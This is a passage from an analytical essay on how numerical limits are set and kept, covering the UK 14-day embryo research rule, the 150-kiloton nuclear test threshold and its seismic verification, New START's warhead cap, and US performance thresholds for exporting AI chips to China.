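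The limit may also discourage work that it allows. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for a longer limit, says researchers avoid projects that come anywhere near 14 days. If so, scientists are keeping well away from the cutoff instead of bunching just below it. That caution would make sense for an experiment that takes months to prepare, carries a criminal penalty if it overruns, and has to end early if the streak appears. Opponents of extension draw a different conclusion from the same shortage of research. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* says that most discoveries have come from the first seven days, so scientists have hardly used the time they already have. Both sides could be partly right, but the technique for growing embryos into the second week was only about five years old when that argument appeared.

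### From 14 days towards 28

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories around the world, dropped its absolute ban on going past 14 days in 2021 and made case-by-case review possible. This replaced a rule with a standard and brought back the individual judgements Warnock had wanted to avoid. The change didn't affect what British scientists could legally do, because guidelines can't override an Act of Parliament.

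In November 2024 Britain's regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending the limit from 14 to 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Peter Thompson, its chief executive, said that keeping embryos alive beyond 14 days was increasingly possible and could provide valuable information, but that the decision belonged to Parliament. In 2025 an international group of experts published a "roadmap" to a 28-day limit, as Progress Educational Trust's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports.

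The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, began its own review in early 2025. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced that more than 100 people from across the UK would meet to discuss the options. The Council expected to publish its findings in summer 2026 but later moved the date to autumn. In early December its *Public dialogue* was still inviting people to explore three possible futures for the limit, and Parliament had not changed the limit.

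### What the extra two weeks might buy

Scientists often call the period between day 14 and day 28 the "black box" of human development. They can watch embryos in the laboratory up to day 14, and from about day 28 they can study tissue donated after a miscarriage or termination. The first organs begin to form during the gap. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) lists the hoped-for benefits of studying this period, including safer and more successful IVF, a better understanding of miscarriage, and ways to prevent or treat heart defects and spina bifida.

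These benefits are speculative. The same briefing gives two reasons for caution: research on the second week is still at an early stage, and an embryo in a dish may not develop as it would in the womb. If it doesn't, a third and fourth week of observation could mislead scientists about real pregnancies. A Nuffield Council workshop in December 2016 found no particular reason to expect rapid progress. But Warnock believed that even two or three more days could teach scientists a surprising amount.

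Supporters of an extension can fairly answer that nobody can demonstrate the value of an illegal experiment. Work on animal embryos gives some indication of that value, but researchers study human embryos partly because species differ.

### Does a line that moves count as a line?

Critics of moving the limit mainly object that its supporters promised it would restrain research and now want to remove it as soon as it does. This objection has little to do with what scientists would learn. If a limit is dropped the first time it prevents research that someone wants to do, it only described what scientists were able to do.

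Warnock took this seriously, although she thought the scientific case for a longer limit was good. For decades opponents of embryo research had predicted that the limit would come to be ignored, as they believed had happened with limits on late abortion. She thought the comparison was poor, because a doctor can point to a particular patient who urgently needs a late abortion, but not to one who urgently needs an embryo kept in the laboratory for a fifteenth day. But she saw that her opponents could now argue that the limit had survived only because nobody was able to break it. She wanted to keep it "at least for the time being", and admitted that her reasons were entirely political rather than scientific. She feared that if the law were reopened, researchers could lose what they had gained since 1990.

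The usual reply is that the limit was always open to review, and the history offers some support for this. The committee's papers described such cutoffs as somewhat arbitrary, and Parliament kept the power to change the number. Franklin argues that such laws have to be changeable to last.

However, the 1984 report also discussed growing a baby entirely outside the womb. It acknowledged public anxiety about this, and responded that such techniques were far off and that growing an embryo beyond 14 days should be a crime. Someone who accepted embryo research on those terms could reasonably have taken the limit as a promise about later technology. Parliament is entitled to change its mind, but it would be wrong to say that people in 1990 had agreed to a limit that would expire once scientists could reach it.

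The limit has restricted research for ten years, and Britain hasn't changed it, so it is also premature to say that the line moves whenever it gets in the way. Some of this is surely inertia, since governments rarely hurry to reopen a debate about embryos. But the inertia comes partly from putting the number in an Act, which neither the scientists nor their regulator can change.

### Why 28?

The proposed limit of 28 days is exactly twice the old one and, like it, a whole number of weeks. Warnock's two or three extra days would have brought the limit to 16 or 17. The twinning argument might support a limit that late, and the Royal College had originally suggested 17. Yet the regulator and the international experts both proposed 28, as Schelling's account of salience would predict. Their choice resembles the Massachusetts court's move from 18 to 21.

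There is also a practical reason for 28 days. Donated tissue becomes available at roughly that point, so there would be less need to grow embryos for longer. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, which excerpts the experts' proposal, says that the closing of the neural tube, which later forms the brain and spinal cord, visibly marks the new cutoff. As in 1984, supporters have a number that is easy to count to and close to a biological event. The case is weaker evidence for salience than it looks, because nobody had a reason to propose 27 or 29 days, even though either limit would lose very little scientifically.

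The reasons for the 14-day limit do not support a 28-day limit, though. Twinning is no longer possible by day 28. The 1984 report's alternative argument, about pain, would put the limit a few days before the central nervous system begins to form at 22 or 23 days. The experts reply that neurons and sensation come after the period they want to study, and a neural tube that has just closed is far from a working brain. But they are asking Parliament to accept both a later limit and a less cautious test than the report's.

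A 28-day limit would also start out untested, because scientists who have obeyed the 14-day limit can't have shown that they can grow an embryo for four weeks. If their cultures fail at day 20, the new limit will be as easy to obey as the 14-day limit was in 1990, and people will have the same argument again when someone reaches day 27.

### Embryos with no day one

The 14-day limit needs a defined starting day. The original 1990 Act counted from the day when egg and sperm were mixed. That wording didn't fit cloning, which makes an embryo without fertilisation, and the amended Act counts from the day on which "the process of creating the embryo began".

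The 14-day limit is harder to apply to stem-cell-based embryo models. Scientists grow these structures from human stem cells, which organise themselves into something resembling an early embryo. There is no fertilisation, and a model need not pass through each stage at an embryo's pace. Age is a good proxy for development in an ordinary embryo, but it can be no guide at all in a model. Suppose a model takes eight days to reach the stage that an embryo reaches in 14. A 14-day limit would let it develop well beyond the point where the law stops research on embryos. An eight-day limit might suit that model but be wrong for another grown from different cells.

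In Britain these models fall outside the rules for embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the law to distinguish them clearly from embryos and to ban placing one in the womb of a woman or an animal. It also wants to prevent scientists from developing models that can feel pain or have awareness, if that ever becomes possible, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*. An inspector can easily tell whether somebody has put a model in a womb, but experts would have to judge in every case whether a cluster of cells can feel pain. Warnock chose a limit in days to avoid the need for such judgments.

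Treating the models as embryos would avoid the need for a new test, but the Nuffield Council considers this disproportionate and says that a similar reading of the law in Australia has effectively halted the research there. For now, scientists in Britain may keep growing a model that resembles an embryo older than 14 days, although they would have to destroy a real embryo of that age.

Some people hope that embryo models will make research on embryos past 14 days unnecessary. In a 2025 briefing, the Nuffield Council said models are unlikely ever to replace embryos, because scientists have to check a model against a real embryo. Checking a model of the third week of development would require embryos that British law does not allow anyone to grow, so better models could increase the pressure to move the limit.

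## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. No court could enforce the limit against either country. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

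The treaty covered only underground tests, because the two countries had already given up testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963. Edward Ifft, the deputy American negotiator, counts in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them of 1.5 megatons (1,500 kilotons) or more. The cap therefore banned tests that at least one side was conducting regularly. But Timerbaev (2007), who negotiated for the Soviet side, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* that both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s. Neither country therefore lost much by giving up very large tests.

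### A blank in the treaty

The delegations finished the text within weeks but left the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a descending scale that allowed one or two tests of over a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. Timerbaev and his colleagues shelved this idea because verifying it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because a treaty that permitted megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad.

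Accounts of how the leaders reached 150 differ. Ernest Graves, an American general who worked on the weapons programme, remembered a first proposal of 50 kilotons, which tripled after the weapons laboratories concluded that 50 would hold back new designs. Timerbaev's diary records a story he heard ten years later from William Hyland, a former aide to Henry Kissinger. In that version, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit. Brezhnev went to another room to confer, then accepted. When Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200, the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen.

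Documents from the time suggest a narrower range. Shortly before the summit, Kissinger (1974) told American agencies in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* that the threshold must be at least 100 kilotons. Ifft remembers the American side moving toward a figure between 100 and 200, with the diplomats wanting a lower limit and the Defense Department a higher one. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, Brezhnev first regretted that the Americans would not accept a complete ban, then agreed to their figure of 150 as "a big concession". Since 150 is the midpoint of Ifft's range, it was probably a compromise between agencies in Washington rather than a focal point. Two governments looking for the most conspicuous number would more likely have settled on 100.

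Some of the treaty's planners doubted that it would do much good. In *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a secret memo to Kissinger that March, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement". Designers could still improve a large warhead by testing it at a reduced yield, or do their big tests before the limit began. Graves wanted 18 months' delay for that purpose and got extra money for the tests, and Kissinger's memorandum ordered a plan to complete all essential testing above 100 kilotons by January 1976. The tests bunched just before the starting date, whereas evasion of a numerical limit usually shows up as bunching just below the number.

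### Fourteen years of waiting

The limit began in 1976, before the US Senate had approved the treaty. Each government announced separately that it would observe 150 kilotons until ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The limit depended on these two statements of intent for 14 years, until the treaty was ratified in December 1990.

Reciprocity is the obvious explanation for why both countries kept to the limit, since a government that tested a 500-kiloton weapon would have freed its rival to do the same. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints a passage about the Geneva conventions in the Second World War from Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence*. Countries with little respect for law or morality often followed the conventions anyway. Schelling thought this was because they wanted the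 same treatment in return and nobody could negotiate a better code in the middle of a war. An unratified treaty can work the same way, by supplying a number that both sides already know. But both countries had finished many of their large tests by 1976, so their compliance is weaker evidence for reciprocity than it would be if they had badly needed more.

Even designers couldn't predict a weapon's yield exactly, so the two governments also reached an understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would be a matter for consultation and not a violation. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted that the Soviets would test up to the threshold while the Americans stayed cautiously below it. But Scowcroft confirmed in a White House memo, *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, that the United States would test at design yields of up to 150 kilotons. If yields come out above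 the design as often as below it, half of all tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit.

The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for engineering, such as making underground storage caverns, and a government could disguise a weapons test as one of these projects. Inspectors can't see intent, so the negotiators classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapons test, and all others counted as peaceful. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton cap to each peaceful explosion.

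### Reading a yield from a tremor

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth as an earthquake does, and instruments thousands of kilometres away record them. Seismologists turn the size of the fastest waves into a magnitude, *m*, which rises with the logarithm of the yield:

m = a + b log Y

*Y* is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, since the logarithm of 1 is zero, and *b* is how much the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. Rearranging the formula to log Y = (m − a) / b gives an estimate of the yield from a recorded magnitude.

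Seismologists get the constants from explosions whose yields they know, and the constants differ between sites. For Nevada, where the Americans knew the yields of their own tests, a widely used published fit has *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists later came to use 4.45 and 0.75. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the wave, whereas the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan.

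The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada constants would calculate the logarithm of the yield as (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.67. That corresponds to a yield of about 465 kilotons, so a lawful test would appear to be more than three times the limit.

| Magnitude | Yield with Nevada constants | Yield with Semipalatinsk constants |
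|---|---|---|
| 5.68 | 150 kt | 44 kt |
| 5.75 | 180 kt | 54 kt |
| 5.80 | 210 kt | 63 kt |
| 6.08 | 465 kt | 150 kt |

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's memo suggests that Washington was making this kind of mistake before the treaty existed. They told Kissinger that a magnitude of 5.75 meant about 140 kilotons in hard rock such as that at Semipalatinsk, but the later constants give 54 kilotons for the same magnitude.

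The negotiators could have avoided the conversion by setting the limit in seismic magnitude. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission proposed a threshold of magnitude 5.8, with five larger tests a year allowed for a limited period, and insisted that any limit apply equally to both countries. Anyone with a good seismograph could have checked compliance. But the same magnitude would have allowed the Americans about 210 kilotons in Nevada and the Soviets about 63 at Semipalatinsk. A limit on yield treated both countries alike and was closer to what mattered militarily, but neither side could measure the other's yields directly.

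The treaty's negotiators knew about this problem. The protocol required each country to give the other the yields and locations of two past explosions in every geologically distinct part of its test sites. Those explosions had to be as close to 150 kilotons as possible and no smaller than 15. With a few accurate yields, American seismologists could have worked out the Semipalatinsk constants in the 1970s. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, so both governments observed the limit while withholding the data needed to check it.

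### "Likely" violations

Ifft recalls that charges of Soviet cheating soon appeared in the American press, mostly through leaks to conservative columnists. In the 1980s the Reagan administration formally stated that a number of Soviet tests had likely violated the limit.

Official estimates by then made some allowance for geology, so the alleged excess was less than threefold. But a partial correction still leaves a large error. A 150-kiloton test registers 0.40 of a magnitude higher at the Soviet site than in Nevada, and an analyst who subtracts only half of that before using the Nevada constants will read the Soviet test as about 260 kilotons. British seismologists corrected more fully and got lower yields. The Americans and the British argued for years, in what Ifft calls the "yield wars", until the Americans accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

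Using the wrong constants pushes every estimate in the same direction. Even with the right ones, random error remains, because a change of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. Suppose, for illustration, that estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true yield 19 times out of 20, and that a country carries out 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons. About ten will appear to break the limit, and the largest will typically appear to be about 220 kilotons. A critic could cite that test alone as seemingly good evidence of cheating, even though the country never exceeded the limit.

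The remedy is to look at all the tests together. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. All the estimates fell within the range expected, at 90 per cent confidence, if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed all 96 explosions reported at the main testing area near Semipalatinsk between 1965 and 1988. They combined the usual magnitude with two other measures of size, which reduces random error as long as the measures don't all share the same errors.

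This evidence does not prove that every Soviet test was lawful. Ifft, writing long after the Cold War, said he still didn't know whether the Soviets had ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, or how often the United States had. There was much less uncertainty about large violations. A one-megaton test at Semipalatinsk would have produced a magnitude of 6.7, too large to mistake for a 150-kiloton test. Seismology was therefore quite good at detecting violations large enough to help weapon designers a great deal, but it could not determine whether a particular test had been 140 kilotons or 170.

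The American and Soviet governments had agreed on how many slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit to forgive each year, but not on how large an estimate had to be before it counted as a breach. Scowcroft's memo told the American ambassador not to commit himself to any figure. Without one, officials who distrusted Moscow could treat any estimate above 150 as cheating. German police, by contrast, allow for measurement error in speed cameras by subtracting 3 per cent from the reading. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without a political judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

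### A cable down a hole

In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to negotiate step by step with Mikhail Gorbachev towards limiting and eventually ending nuclear tests, if the two sides first fixed the verification of the existing treaties. Gorbachev accepted the offer.

The Americans wanted to measure yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole near the bomb's and lower a coaxial cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. Close to a nuclear explosion, the speed of the shock wave depends on the yield, so the measurement avoids the thousands of kilometres of rock that caused the argument. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, held that distant seismographs weren't accurate enough for effective verification. Unlike a seismograph abroad, however, CORRTEX needs the host's consent.

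Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides were satisfied. The visits also helped the seismologists, because an explosion of known yield lets them check the constants for its site.

New protocols followed in June 1990. Each country had to announce its tests in advance, and the other could measure the yield of any test above 50 kilotons itself and send inspectors to any above 35. For some tests it could also use three seismic stations in the host country. Because these thresholds were below the limit, inspectors would see many lawful tests instead of arguing afterwards about suspicious ones. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the limit had gone 14 years without proper verification. Soviet teams monitored two American tests under the treaty before the United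 States stopped testing in 1992. American teams never monitored a Soviet test, because Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing in 1991.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling had argued in 1960 that zero is easier to agree on than any positive amount. Japan used poison gas in China during the Second World War, but the main powers fighting in Europe did not use it on each other's forces, and Schelling attributed this largely to a tacit understanding. Allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which a rule of "no gas" avoided. He applied the same argument to atomic weapons in Korea and thought that a tacit limit on their size would have been much harder to keep, because zero was the only obvious limit. He developed the point in *Arms and Influence* by asking why, if ten nuclear weapons were acceptable, eleven would not be.

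Two hostile governments largely kept to the 150-kiloton cap, although it was a limit on size with no obvious justification. The treaty shows that rivals who can talk don't need a conspicuous number. This is consistent with Schelling's argument, which was about understandings between enemies who could barely communicate. In the same discussion of Korea, he accepted that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could draw a line almost anywhere. Rivals who can talk still need some way to tell whether the other side has kept to the limit, and a limit above zero made that difficult. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, called it easy to detect and identify explosions near the limit, but called estimating their yields "remarkably contentious".

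A complete ban removes the need to estimate yields, because any nuclear explosion breaks it, but somebody has to detect very small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic networks could identify explosions of less than one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. A country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity, and small explosions are also harder to tell from earthquakes and mining blasts. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can rule out a very small secret test. That standard is too strict. The 150-kiloton limit wasn't verifiable by that standard either, and a treaty can be worth having if the tests that might escape notice are too small to matter much.

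A limit of zero also doesn't suit a government that wants to keep testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 18 months in the 1980s and invited the United States to join it. Feiveson and Paine (1987) report that the Reagan administration flatly rejected a complete ban, and Soviet testing resumed. The pause was a conspicuous signal, but it failed because the two governments wanted different things.

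When the nuclear powers negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, zero proved easier to agree on than a small limit. They first discussed exempting tiny experiments, but their preferred limits ranged from the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT to a few hundred tons, and they could not agree on one, much as Schelling would have predicted. In 1995 France and then the United States came out for zero, and the others eventually followed.

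The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not yet entered into force, according to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation. This is weaker evidence against a limit of zero than it seems, because the 150-kiloton treaty needed only two ratifications and still took 16 years to get them, while the complete ban needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. Countries have mostly observed the ban anyway. In the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear explosion. But in 2019 an American intelligence chief said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests, and outsiders had no good way to check.

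Zero therefore seems to be the stronger focal point once governments are willing to stop testing, because they don't have to choose a number and a single clear explosion is a breach. But a limit above zero is easier to agree on, because each side can pick one that leaves its most important programmes alone. American opponents of the 1974 treaty feared that it would put the country on a slippery slope to a complete ban, while many arms-control advocates feared that it would delay one. Testing didn't stop until 18 years later, after the Cold War had ended.

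### 1,550 warheads after New START

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The total was partly a convention, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. For missiles, inspectors visited bases and counted the warheads on a chosen missile, because satellite images show silos but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

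Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, which also ended the exchange of data, but said it would keep to the limits. American officials later reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might have slightly exceeded it at times. The limit therefore held, at least roughly, for almost six years after inspections stopped, although doubts about small breaches grew as less information became available.

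New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026). The offer resembled the arrangement of 1976, when each side announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit without a treaty in force. The number 1,550 was also much better known than 150 had been in 1974, and both countries had already built their forces around it. But its familiarity did not resolve the disagreement over which countries should be bound. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

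Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, Kommersant's source said the two governments were not discussing the subject at all. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said Washington had not announced an increase in warheads but was ready to load spare ones onto its missiles, though this is one side's account, in Russian state media. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

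Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported in November that Russia and its allies regretted the failure of Putin's offer. Later that month, Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Russia and the United States may still be at or near 1,550 warheads each, since adding warheads to missiles and submarines takes time and money. But no treaty now limits them to that number, and neither has inspectors who could count the other's warheads.

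## Performance limits on exported chips

The United States limits the performance of computers and chips that companies can sell to China without a licence. A fixed limit is harder to maintain because chip companies can redesign their products to fit it, sometimes within weeks, and because chips get faster every year.

### The supercomputer on the desk

In the 1990s, American officials measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the export limit rose. The limit varied by country from 1996, and the later figures are for a group that included China, Russia and India.

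| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | To define a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Newer technology and more uses |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians | Officials doubted they could control slower machines |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians | Similar machines on sale abroad |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 | Similar machines on sale abroad |
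| 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton thought the measure meaningless, but a law required a limit |
| 2002 | 190,000 | A forecast of more powerful servers |

By 1997 many personal computers exceeded the 1992 limit of 195 MTOPS, and new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If that limit had stayed in place, exporters would have needed a licence for almost every office computer.

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years. Chips were doubling in speed roughly every 18 months, which explains only a fortyfold increase. Manufacturers had also begun putting many processors in one machine, and a server with 32 of them could account for most of the rest.

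*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows how weak the case for the last increase was. The increase began with a letter from a computer-industry coalition. The President's report to Congress then listed ten companies that it said would soon sell 32-processor servers based on Intel's Itanium chip. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Defense officials said they had chosen 190,000 based on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level could do 98 per cent of the US military's own computing.

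The old limit of 85,000 had not stopped many sales either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers at or above it and approved 15.

The State Department argued that controls no longer worked because buyers could link smaller computers together. A Defense Department analysis had found that such clusters were less capable than a single powerful machine. Both could be right, since a cluster can be good enough for one job and poor at another, but MTOPS ratings did not distinguish clusters from single machines.

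The United States replaced MTOPS in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explains that MTOPS was hard to calculate and overrated ordinary machines. The new formula weighted vector supercomputers, which were more useful for weapons work, three times as heavily as other machines. It also ignored arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips did quickly for multimedia, because counting it had inflated some scores by up to a factor of two. AI later made this arithmetic valuable, so the next limits had to count it again.

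### Two cutoffs and one slower link

In October 2022 the US government set limits aimed at AI chips. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also move data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, which gives the same score. The rule counted link speed because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

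Nvidia's older A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. The government had apparently set the limits with that chip in mind. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both cutoffs, so Nvidia only had to lower one. Within about a month it was offering the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. This chip could legally go to China even though its processing score was more than three times the cutoff.

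The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. Any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop companies selling several smaller chips in place of a big one, the rule also used performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Cutting a chip in half halves its score but leaves its density the same. Controls began at a score of 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more, and at 2,400 for chips with a density between 1.6 and 3.2.

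Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2.9. It was 1.3 per cent below the cutoff of 2,400. The published specifications show what Nvidia gave up and what it kept:

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Limit that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Reached both 2022 cutoffs |
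| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Below 600 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Reached both 2022 cutoffs |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Below 600 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Below 2,400 at its density |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Below the 2026 ceilings for case-by-case review |

Once the rules stopped counting link speed, Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, since neither rule counted memory speed. This bunching is deliberate and much more precise than the bunching among German drivers.

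The density cutoff was harder to get around. A chip with a score of 2,368 would have crossed it if the chip were smaller than 740 square millimetres, so Nvidia used as much silicon for an H20 as for an H100, even though the H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance.

### From a number to a negotiation

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, although the chip was still below the published limits. A published limit gives companies little advance notice if the government can override it with a letter, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

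According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the government reversed itself three months later. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips in return for licences. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down.

That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H200s would pass through the United States first so that the government could collect the fee as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

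Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials judge each export licence application individually if the chip's processing score is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s. Previously, they presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips.

According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, AMD's MI325X has a processing score of 20,800, which is 1 per cent below the new ceiling. AMD was already selling the chip, so the government fitted the ceiling to it, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit an earlier limit.

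The rule also makes it hard to repeat what Nvidia did with the H20. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant has to explain any change to its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States, and exporters must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer because of these sales.

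Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change by saying that controls should evolve with technology, in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. The critical essay *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* blames Nvidia's lobbying and stresses that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, though the ratio of their processing scores is 6.7.

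Kaplow's cost comparison partly supports the government's use of case-by-case review. The bureau expected only about 100 extra applications a year, so officials can examine each one, whereas police could not do the same for every speeding driver. But case-by-case review gives applicants a reason to lobby, and few have as much money to lobby with as Nvidia. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Officials can have good reasons to speed up a slow process, but under a fixed cutoff there would have been no individual reviews for him to speed up.

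Some senators wanted to stop the President from changing the limit. The SAFE Chips Act, a bipartisan bill from December 2025, would require the government, for 30 months, to refuse licences for any chip more advanced than those China could already buy. It would have made the H200 sales illegal.

### Whose permission counted

For months after the January rule, Nvidia sold China very few H200s. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

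By then China had its own case-by-case system for import licenses. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

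Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Technopolis News reports that China had been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

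For most of 2026, then, the American ceiling of 21,000 was probably not what kept H200s out of China. But it still stopped Chinese companies from legally importing the Blackwell chips they wanted, which exceeded it.

### Counting the data centre

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing any chips. In November 2026 the United States set a limit on this. The purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

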